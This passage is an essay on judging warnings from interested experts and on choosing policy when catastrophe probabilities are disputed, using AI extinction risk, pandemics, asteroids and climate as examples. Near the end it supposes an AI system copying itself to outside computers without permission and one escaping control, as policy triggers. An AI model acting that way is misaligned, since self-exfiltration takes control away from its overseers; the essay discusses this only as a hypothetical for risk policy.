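The exception is a speaker who is more likely to warn when the danger is false than when it is real. Her warning is evidence of safety. Klement calls such a source "anti-reliable", not merely unreliable. A toy fortune-telling ball is unreliable, but half of its answers to yes-or-no questions are still right, so they are no reason to believe the opposite.

A company might hide a real fault for fear of lawsuits but talk about an imaginary one that made its product sound powerful. If it would warn 30% of the time when the danger is real and 90% of the time when it isn't, a warning should lower a listener's belief in the danger from 1% to 0.3%. Critics who say that AI companies invent dangers to advertise their products are making nearly this argument. But they would also have to show that the companies would be less likely to warn of a real danger than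 an imaginary one, and Klement thinks such sources are rare.

Ordinary people seem to make the exception readily. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked people to rate how convincing claims were from 0 to 10, and then to rate them again after learning who had made them. One claim, attributed to either a specialist nurse or a drug addict, was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.8 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. When the experiment was repeated with different participants, the rise was 2.2 and the fall 1.7. Some of the fall may be due to the wording of the question, because a person could find a claim less convincing from a drug addict without thinking it less likely to be true. But if the ratings do reflect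 belief, people believed the claims from unreliable sources less than their other evidence supported.

Collins and colleagues also tested whether a surprising claim makes people trust the speaker less. It did in one experiment, while the repeat was inconclusive. Such a loss of trust can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose a speaker has a 50% chance of being reliable, in which case she is always right, and otherwise says "danger" or "safe" at random. After she warns of a danger, two listeners who began with different beliefs about it should end up as follows:

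| Belief in the danger before | Belief after | Trust in the speaker before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 50% | 2% |
| 30% | 56% | 50% | 38% |

The sceptical listener now thinks the speaker is almost certainly unreliable, but only because she said something he found improbable. If he then argues that the danger must be imaginary because an untrustworthy person warned of it, he is counting his original doubt twice. This could easily happen in the dispute over AI, since anyone who finds extinction absurd will naturally look for another reason why people talk about it. Evidence of a motive adds something only if it has an independent source, such as the speaker's finances or earlier statements.

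### How much an interested speaker can convey

So far the speaker has only been able to warn or not warn. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) let her say anything she likes to a listener who knows that her interests differ slightly from his. They proved that she can credibly report only the broad category that the truth falls into, and that she can convey more of what she knows when their interests are closer.

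A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose the severity of a hazard is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. A government wants to spend an amount equal to the severity. An adviser knows the severity but always wants the government to spend 10 more. If the government believed her figures, she would add 10 to each one. The government would expect this and subtract 10, so she would add more, and the government would soon learn nothing from her exact figures.

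She can still credibly say "low" or "high", as long as both sides understand that the boundary is at 30. The government spends 15, the middle of the range from 0 to 30, if she says "low", and 65 if she says "high". If the severity is exactly 30, she would like it to spend 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. She prefers 15 at any lower severity and 65 at any higher one, so she has no reason to lie.

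The size of the adviser's bias determines how many categories can work:

| Extra spending the adviser wants | Most categories she can credibly use | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 |
| 10 | 2 | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 or more | 1 | 0–100 |

In the last row she can convey nothing, which is what people who dismiss all interested warnings assume. If her bias is smaller, the government should still listen, but take a report of "95" to mean only "above 30". The categories get wider towards the alarming end, so someone who gains from alarm can be fairly precise about small dangers but only vague about large ones.

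The government in the model knows exactly how biased the speaker is. In most real disputes, listeners have to guess, and their guesses differ.

### What restores the weight of a warning

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
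- whether other experts agree
- credentials and other experts' assessments of the two
- interests and biases
- track records

Interests are only one item on this list, though often one of the easiest to find out about. Goldman thinks a layperson is justified in trusting an apparently unbiased expert over a clearly biased one when there is nothing else to go on. He considers track records potentially the best evidence, because laypeople can often check predictions they couldn't have made themselves. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, and the short-range scores from the 2022 forecasting tournament were little help in judging them.

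A statement that goes against the speaker's interest is much more informative than one that serves it. Suppose someone who benefits from alarm would warn of a danger 99% of the time if it were real and 90% of the time if it weren't. If we initially thought the danger was 1% likely to be real, her warning should raise that only to 1.1%, but her saying there is no danger should lower it to 0.1%. Edward Teller wanted to test nuclear weapons on asteroids, so his concession that small asteroids weren't a problem was better evidence than anything he had said in favour of the tests.

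Costly acts can also help distinguish sincere speakers from opportunists. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends Crawford and Sobel's model by adding messages in which misreporting is costly to the speaker. Giving up shares to resign, as Jacob Coxon did, may work similarly. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more willing a sincere person would be than an opportunist to make the sacrifice. If 10% of sincere employees would resign and only 0.5% of opportunists would, a resignation favours sincerity by 20 to 1. If resigning leads to a lucrative career as a critic, more opportunists will be willing to do it and the ratio will be lower.

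But a person's sacrifice, however large, shows only that she believes what she says. Suppose a sincere expert would be 90% likely to believe in the danger if it were real, and 20% likely to believe in it if it weren't. A listener who initially gave the danger a 1% chance of being real would then raise his estimate to only about 4%, even if he were certain she was sincere. To raise it further, he would need evidence that people like her are rarely wrong about such things.

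A speaker's motive doesn't matter when others can check the reasons for the warning, because those reasons don't depend on the speaker's honesty or judgement. Once astronomers have published an asteroid's orbit, for example, others can check it, whether or not the astronomers wanted a new telescope. A layperson who can't follow the calculation can still see whether rivals with a motive to find a mistake have found one. Goldman suggests watching whether one expert can answer each of the other's points while the other can answer none. He warns that a quick and polished speaker may just be well coached.

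### Many warnings from one circle

Agreement between experts seems like a good reason to believe them, but its value depends on how they came to agree. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. If Anna and Bill both warn of a danger, the combined ratio is

P(Anna warns given danger) / P(Anna warns given no danger) × P(Bill warns given danger and Anna's warning) / P(Bill warns given no danger and Anna's warning)

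If Bill repeats everything Anna says, the top and bottom of the second fraction are both 1, and his warning adds no evidence to hers. It also adds none if he repeats only 40% of what she says, as long as he is equally likely to repeat her whether she is right or wrong. His warning can add evidence only if he might have noticed if she were wrong.

Suppose a thousand people read the same books and trust the same few thinkers, and there is a 4% chance that they would all have become convinced of the danger even if it didn't exist. However many of them speak up, their warnings have a combined likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.04 = 25, enough to raise belief from 1% to 20%. Three people who reached their views independently, each with a ratio of 18 as in the first row of the earlier table, would raise it to 98%.

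Members of one circle can still provide separate evidence if they check each other's work. In Goldman's example, someone hears a colleague's reasons, looks for objections the colleague never considered, and finds that none succeeds. Agreement between people with different interests is stronger evidence still, because the same temptation is unlikely to have misled them all. Exxon's early projections of warming, for example, matched those of independent scientists.

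Goldman also describes a bias that would affect a whole field. Researchers who compete with other fields for money might habitually exaggerate to outsiders how strong their evidence is. Asking a second expert, the usual remedy, wouldn't help much, because that expert would probably share the bias. This is the most serious version of the charge of opportunism. A listener could test it by asking specialists in neighbouring fields, who understand the methods but compete for the same funds. Because they have an interest in finding fault, their agreement would be more informative than their criticism.

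People understand the value of independent reports better than they apply it. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, gave 465 people reports on a warehouse fire. One investigator had read a colleague's report before writing his own, and another hadn't. Most participants said they would rather hear from the one who hadn't, but both reports changed their minds by about the same amount. Madsen and colleagues think their design may be partly responsible, because everyone read both reports and had to imagine having seen only one.

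### People paid to reassure

The same test applies to someone whose job is to say a product is safe. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies.

To see what this could mean for a reader, suppose that both kinds of sponsor studied the same mix of drugs, that the non-profit studies were always right, and that the companies' studies never criticised a good drug. Of every 100 drugs, 38 were then bad, and the companies' studies criticised only 5 of them. The other 33 were among the 95 that got through without criticism. Learning that a company's study found nothing wrong would therefore lower the chance that a drug was bad only from 38% to 35%, while an unfavourable study from a company would settle the matter. (The companies may really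 have paid for studies mainly of drugs they expected to do well. If so, their favourable results deserve more weight than this.)

A speaker's motive to reassure or to warn doesn't show that his claim is false. When the head of a company that sells AI chips calls warnings of extinction made up, a listener who distrusts him should believe whatever the other evidence supports. The denial should make the listener more worried only if he thinks the executive would be more likely to issue it if the danger were real.

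Companies that want people to believe their reassurances can often publish test results. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a type of model, introduced by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose everyone knows that a product has a 1%, 2% or 5% chance of failing disastrously, and that its maker can prove which. A company with a 1% risk will publish the proof. Customers will then assume that a company that publishes nothing has a risk of 2% or 5%, so a company with a 2% risk will publish too. Only a company with a 5% risk gains nothing by publishing, so customers can infer its risk from its silence. They can't infer this if the company may never have run the tests, which gives a company that fears the results a reason not to run them.

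## How should one decide when the probability is disputed?

Even after a government has discounted the claims of people with a stake in the answer, it may still face one group of experts who put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and another who put it at 5%. It can often choose a policy without knowing which group is right, because it only needs to know whether a precaution is worth taking.

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L, and a precaution that costs C would lower the probability of the disaster by Δ. By expected value, the precaution is worth buying if

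Δ × L > C

The size of the risk doesn't appear in this formula, although Δ can't be larger than the risk. A large danger that nobody knows how to reduce may therefore justify less spending than a small one that is easy to reduce.

### What a government would pay

American agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Economists estimate that price from data such as what people pay for bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That total is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

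Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the lowest of these figures to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and assume it would lower the risk over a decade by 0.1 percentage points:

1. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
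2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion today.

They put the cost at less than $400 billion, so the package passes. Most of their assumptions are cautious, but they don't derive the 0.1 points from evidence about the measures. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and say the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Their best guess is 0.5 points.

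It helps to turn the calculation round and ask how well the package would have to work. At a cost of $400 billion it breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 points, or by 0.025 points with the department's main figure and a 3% discount rate. Shulman and Thornley get their estimate of the total risk mainly from Toby Ord, whose figures for the three hazards combine to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. Other readers will start from a lower figure:

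| Risk over the decade | Share the package must remove, cautious assumptions | Share it must remove, main figure and 3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 62% | 25% |
| 0.05% | Impossible | 50% |

Someone who accepts Ord's figures can support the package even while strongly doubting that it would work. But on the cautious assumptions, a person who puts the risk at 0.05% should reject it even if it would work perfectly, at least as protection against catastrophes of this size.

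But each part of the package can be judged separately. About $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in listed costs would go on measures against pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley can justify that part without any disputed forecast. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests an annual risk of about 1%. Lowering that risk to 0.8% would be worth 0.2% × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures' annual cost.

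AI gets at most $10 billion, although it accounts for more than half of the estimated risk. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, or roughly 0.05% a decade. Even at that rate, the research would have to remove only about 3% of the risk to break even. People who disagree about the danger could still discuss whether the research would achieve that.

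None of these sums counts people who haven't been born. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive in 2025. Longtermists, who focus on humanity's distant future, often appeal to the enormous number of people who might live later. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't use that argument, because it would justify almost any sacrifice today, such as cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety.

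### How low should the bar be?

Price thinks public debate needs a slogan for the principle that worse outcomes deserve attention at lower probabilities. He suggests "Big bang, low bar". He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one.

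The principle follows from expected value. Let F be the cost of a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, and M the net benefit if the disaster really was coming. The precaution is worth taking when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed disaster is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is worth acting on when the probability of disaster is above about 0.1%. Price concludes that people who want to set aside a warning of catastrophe must show that the catastrophe is extremely improbable, while those who want the warning taken seriously have much less to prove.

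He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. He doesn't specify a period, so "one in 10 million" could refer to a year, a century or each new AI model. The limit is also arbitrary. If it had to fall in proportion to the number of deaths, and a crash kills 200 people, a disaster that killed 8 billion would have to be 40 million times rarer than a crash, or one in 400 trillion. Nobody could show that any technology was that safe, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would always be larger.

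So the principle works better as a rule about what to investigate than about what to permit. The burden of proof also depends on the precaution. For a study that costs $1 million, F is tiny, so a slight possibility of disaster is enough to justify it. For a permanent ban on a technology that might cure diseases, F could be enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want restrictions, and they could be right about bans even if Price is right about studies.

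### Pascal's mugging

If a bad enough disaster deserves attention however improbable it is, anyone can justify any demand by describing one that is bad enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name coined by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, enough for one happy day. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers to repay Pascal in extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected value of that offer is 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over. Because Pascal values every extra day as much as the last, the mugger can always make up for his doubts by promising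 more days.

One way out is for Pascal to find larger promises less credible. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that Pascal reasons this way earlier in the story, when he gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying 100 livres but a much lower chance of repaying 20,000. If a promise 200 times as large is at least 200 times less credible, raising the offer gains the mugger nothing. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations, and explores how far this would protect him.

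These defences are harder to use against *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, in which the mugger has no magic. He asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. Citing research on existential risk, he argues that humanity's future might be enormously long and valuable, and that any everyday action has some infinitesimal chance of affecting it.

Price replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". That is fair even on the sceptics' figures, since the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is about 38 trillion times as large as Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion, and people buy insurance against less likely events.

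But the reply concerns the size of the risk, while the formula depends on how much a precaution would reduce it. Someone might agree that the risk is 5% and then ask for $1 billion for a project that would lower it by one in a quadrillion. At $7 million a life, that reduction is worth about $56 in total to the 8 billion people now alive. The project looks attractive only if the calculation includes a vast number of future people, which is the second mugger's trick. So people who ask for money to prevent a catastrophe should say how much their project would reduce the risk and give some reason to believe it.

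### Heavy tails and the dismal theorem

Cost-benefit analysis can also break down in cases other than Pascal's mugging. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that the expected loss is infinite if the distribution of harm has a heavy enough tail and people are averse enough to ruin. He called this the dismal theorem.

The heavy tail comes from ignorance. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If we know its average and spread, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If we have to estimate both from ten observations, the chance rises to about 1 in 2,000, because the true spread may be larger than our estimate. More observations thin the tail but never remove it, and we have no observations of the most extreme disasters.

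Whether the expected loss is infinite depends on a race between probability and harm. Suppose a disaster that leaves people with 1% of their normal consumption is 1,000 times rarer than one that leaves them with 10%, and so on for each further tenfold fall. Economists measure how steeply the harm rises by a number called relative risk aversion:

| Relative risk aversion | Harm after each tenfold fall | Contribution to the expected loss |
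|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times as great | 100 times smaller at each step |
| 4 | 1,000 times as great | The same at each step |
| 5 | 10,000 times as great | 10 times larger at each step |

In the first row the contributions add up to a finite total. In the other two they never stop adding up.

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of the economics of climate change, objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He expanded on this in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). If we could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion, the kind of utility function that Weitzman used would imply that we should pay, however improbable the impact, because it treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. Real societies tolerate a tiny chance of ruin if removing it is extremely expensive. The theorem also doesn't show whether a policy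 would help. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to the choice of policy, however much they added to the expected loss.

He then tested the tail itself against declines in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With a tail like the one in the table, he concluded, the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But the very worst declines had a heavier tail, which would lower that threshold to about 3.4. National disasters may also be a poor guide to a global one, because a collapsing country can get food and aid from abroad and the whole world can't.

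Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that removing the infinity doesn't remove the problem. If an analyst assumes that consumption can't fall below 1% of normal, changing that limit to 0.1% would make the expected loss in the last row of the table about ten times as large. No data could show which limit is right, so the analyst's choice would determine the answer.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about the climate evidence. Weitzman assumed a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by more than 10 °C, a figure he called unbelievably crude. Nordhaus criticised how Weitzman had averaged the studies, and argued from ice cores that the warming couldn't exceed about 12 °C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that a doubling would very likely cause between 2 and 5 °C of warming. That favours Nordhaus, although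 Weitzman's figure also included slow effects, such as methane from thawing soils, that the usual measure leaves out.

Nordhaus was right that the theorem can't justify unlimited spending. But he agreed that extreme events deserve careful attention, citing asteroids and "robotic enslavement" as examples. Weitzman advised repeating the analysis with many different assumptions about the extremes. If the recommended policy changes each time, officials should know, because they couldn't see that from a single precise figure.

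### Precautionary rules

Some people would rather apply a precautionary principle than calculate. The weak version says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, and the strong version says that uncertainty is itself a reason to act. The European Union has written the principle into a treaty, but Carter and Peterson consider that wording unhelpfully vague as a decision rule. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, report that critics say the same of current formulations in general.

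The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make it more exact in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He borrowed a rule called maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and he adapted conditions from John Rawls for when to use it:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond what the safe option guarantees.
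- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic possibilities, which rules out the mugger's magic.

Asteroids fail the first condition, because astronomers can calculate fairly good probabilities. AI arguably meets the first and third, but people disagree about the other two. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer cares a great deal about the gains, and some people don't think extinction by AI is realistic. Gardiner's conditions therefore explain why reasonable people might disagree about precaution but don't settle the disagreement. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that any single principle captures our intuitions and argues that several separate practices from navigation do better.

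The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more basic objection to the strong principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks too, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator who delays a drug to check its safety may let patients die. Weitzman similarly asked how the heavy tail of climate change compares with the tails of proposed remedies such as geoengineering. A pause in AI research might prevent an accident or give the lead to a less careful developer. Sunstein did accept a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as officials consider what the precaution costs.

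A less extreme rule gives the worst case extra weight but still counts the other outcomes. Suppose a risky option has a 1% chance of ruin, worth 0, and is otherwise worth 100, while a safe option is worth 95. The risky option has the higher expected value, 99 to 95. If we weight the worst case as though its probability were 10%, the safe option wins, 95 to 90. If the safe option were worth only 60, we would choose the risky one under this rule but still choose the safe one under maximin.

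Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two justifications for such weights. The first is that nobody knows the probabilities, so we should assume unfavourable ones. The second is that avoiding the worst outcome matters more to us even when we do know them. She considers the second a better foundation for precaution. It also lets people defend a cautious policy without exaggerating a probability.

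Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) would move attention away from the worst case altogether. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found many bold claims with little support, and recommended studying how AI is embedded in society today, including who controls its infrastructure. An advantage of this approach is that researchers can observe those conditions. But the review left out preprints and reports, where much of the technical work on AI appears, and its search ended in September 2024. Weak arguments in the literature are also no reason to ignore severity, since a government still has to decide how much weight to give a small chance of a very large loss.

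### Choosing without an agreed number

Instead of forcing experts to agree, a government can test each measure against the whole range of their estimates. In this invented example, the disaster would cost $100 trillion, and experts put its probability over the next decade at anything from 0.1% to 5%:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Benefit at 0.1% | Benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
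| Monitoring | $1 billion | 2% | $2 billion | $100 billion |
| Strict licensing | $200 billion | 20% | $20 billion | $1 trillion |
| A ten-year halt | $5 trillion | 50% | $50 billion | $2.5 trillion |

Monitoring is worth its cost at both ends of the range, so sceptics and worriers can both support it. The halt is not worth its cost at either end, though it would be at 5% if the loss were ten times as large. Only the decision on licensing depends on who is right, because licensing breaks even at a probability of 1%. The experts could therefore discuss whether the probability is above or below 1% instead of arguing about the exact figure.

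If they still can't agree, the government could compare how much it would regret each choice if that choice proved wrong. Licensing would waste $180 billion if the sceptics were right, while rejecting it would forgo $800 billion if the worriers were right. Minimising the largest regret would favour licensing, but it would do so even if only one expert in a thousand believed the 5%. A single extreme estimate can therefore decide the matter if the government allows it into the range.

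The government could also pay for better evidence. If 0.1% and 5% are equally likely to be right, licensing at once is worth $310 billion on average after its cost. If a study could first reveal the true figure, the government would license only when the risk was 5%, and the average would rise to $400 billion, so the study would be worth up to $90 billion. A telescope survey of asteroids is close to such a study and costs far less. Nobody knows how to run one for AI. In the 2023 project, the answer to even a good short-term question was expected to close only a small part of the gap between the two sides.

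A government can also agree in advance to act if something observable happens, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers without permission. People who disagree about the probability can both support this, because each side expects its own forecast to come true. Suppose the event would trigger restrictions costing $200 billion. Sceptics who give it a 2% chance expect the agreement to cost $4 billion, which they might accept in exchange for no restrictions now. Those who are more worried, and put the chance at 50%, expect the restrictions to take effect when they are needed.

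A trigger works only if people can see it in time and respond faster than the harm develops. Weitzman used this point to argue against waiting to see how bad climate change becomes. By his figures, about 70% of the carbon dioxide we add to the air is still there after 10 years, 35% after a century and 20% after a thousand years, so much of the damage would already be unavoidable by the time a warning arrived. An AI system that escaped control might leave even less time. Companies and governments may also be tempted to move the threshold once they are close to it, so it helps if someone independent decides whether it has been reached.

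### Could the benefit be overstated?

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises both factors in the calculation. In his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he argues that the evidence offered for published estimates of existential risk, including some of Ord's, doesn't support figures that high. His criticism is a good reason to lower an estimate that rests on a weak argument, but only as far as the other evidence suggests.

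His other criticism is more surprising. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues that people who think the danger is great should value efforts to reduce it less than they usually do. Suppose each century of human life is worth v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The future is then worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If we get through this century, we have its value and the value of everything after it, which comes to v/r. Lowering this century's risk by δ is therefore worth δ × v/r. With a reduction of 0.1 percentage points:

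| Risk in every century | Expected future | Gain from the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 6 months |
| 1% | 99 centuries | 10 years |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 100 years |

If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, humanity will probably die out soon anyway, so surviving this century gains little. The claim that a tiny reduction in risk has astronomical value depends on the risk being low in later centuries.

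Many longtermists think humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. If the risk is 20% a century now but will drop to 0.1%, the same reduction is again worth 100 years. Thorstad replies that such a large and lasting drop needs a strong argument, particularly from people who believe that new technology keeps making the world more dangerous. His model is very simple and would give larger gains if life improved from century to century, but it still shows that an estimate of this century's risk isn't enough to establish how much the distant future is worth protecting.

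The objection hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's case, which counts the deaths of people living now. A government that spends $400 billion to protect its own citizens doesn't need to know whether humanity will last another four centuries or a thousand.

### What official assessments do

The British government's National Risk Register rates emergencies by likelihood and impact. It avoids false precision by using five bands of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. These are the chances of an event within five years for accidents and natural hazards, and within two years for deliberate attacks. The 2025 edition puts a pandemic in the 5–25% band and gives it the highest rating for impact.

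These bands suit ordinary emergencies better than the largest ones. The lowest band covers any risk below 0.2% over five years, which at a constant rate is 3.9% over a century. The median superforecaster's 1% chance of extinction by 2100 would fall in that band, while the specialists' 6%, or about 0.4% over five years, would fall in the next one. The top band for deaths starts at about 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same rating as one that killed 20 million. The register can help a local council decide what to prepare for, but it can't show by itself how much more a government should spend on the worst cases.

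The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required an assessment of such risks. RAND's assessment, published in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covered asteroids and comets, super-eruptions, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep doing so over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. It treated AI partly as a hazard that could worsen the others. It recommended research where the evidence was thin and plans where the evidence was good enough to support them.

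The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, doesn't offer a single probability of catastrophe either. It separates harms already observed, such as fraud and cyberattacks, from less certain ones such as a loss of control, on which it says experts disagree. Governments face what it calls an "evidence dilemma", because those that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The dilemma is much less severe for a cheap, reversible measure, such as requiring companies to report accidents, than for a ban. The report makes no policy recommendations, so each government has to decide how much evidence each measure needs.
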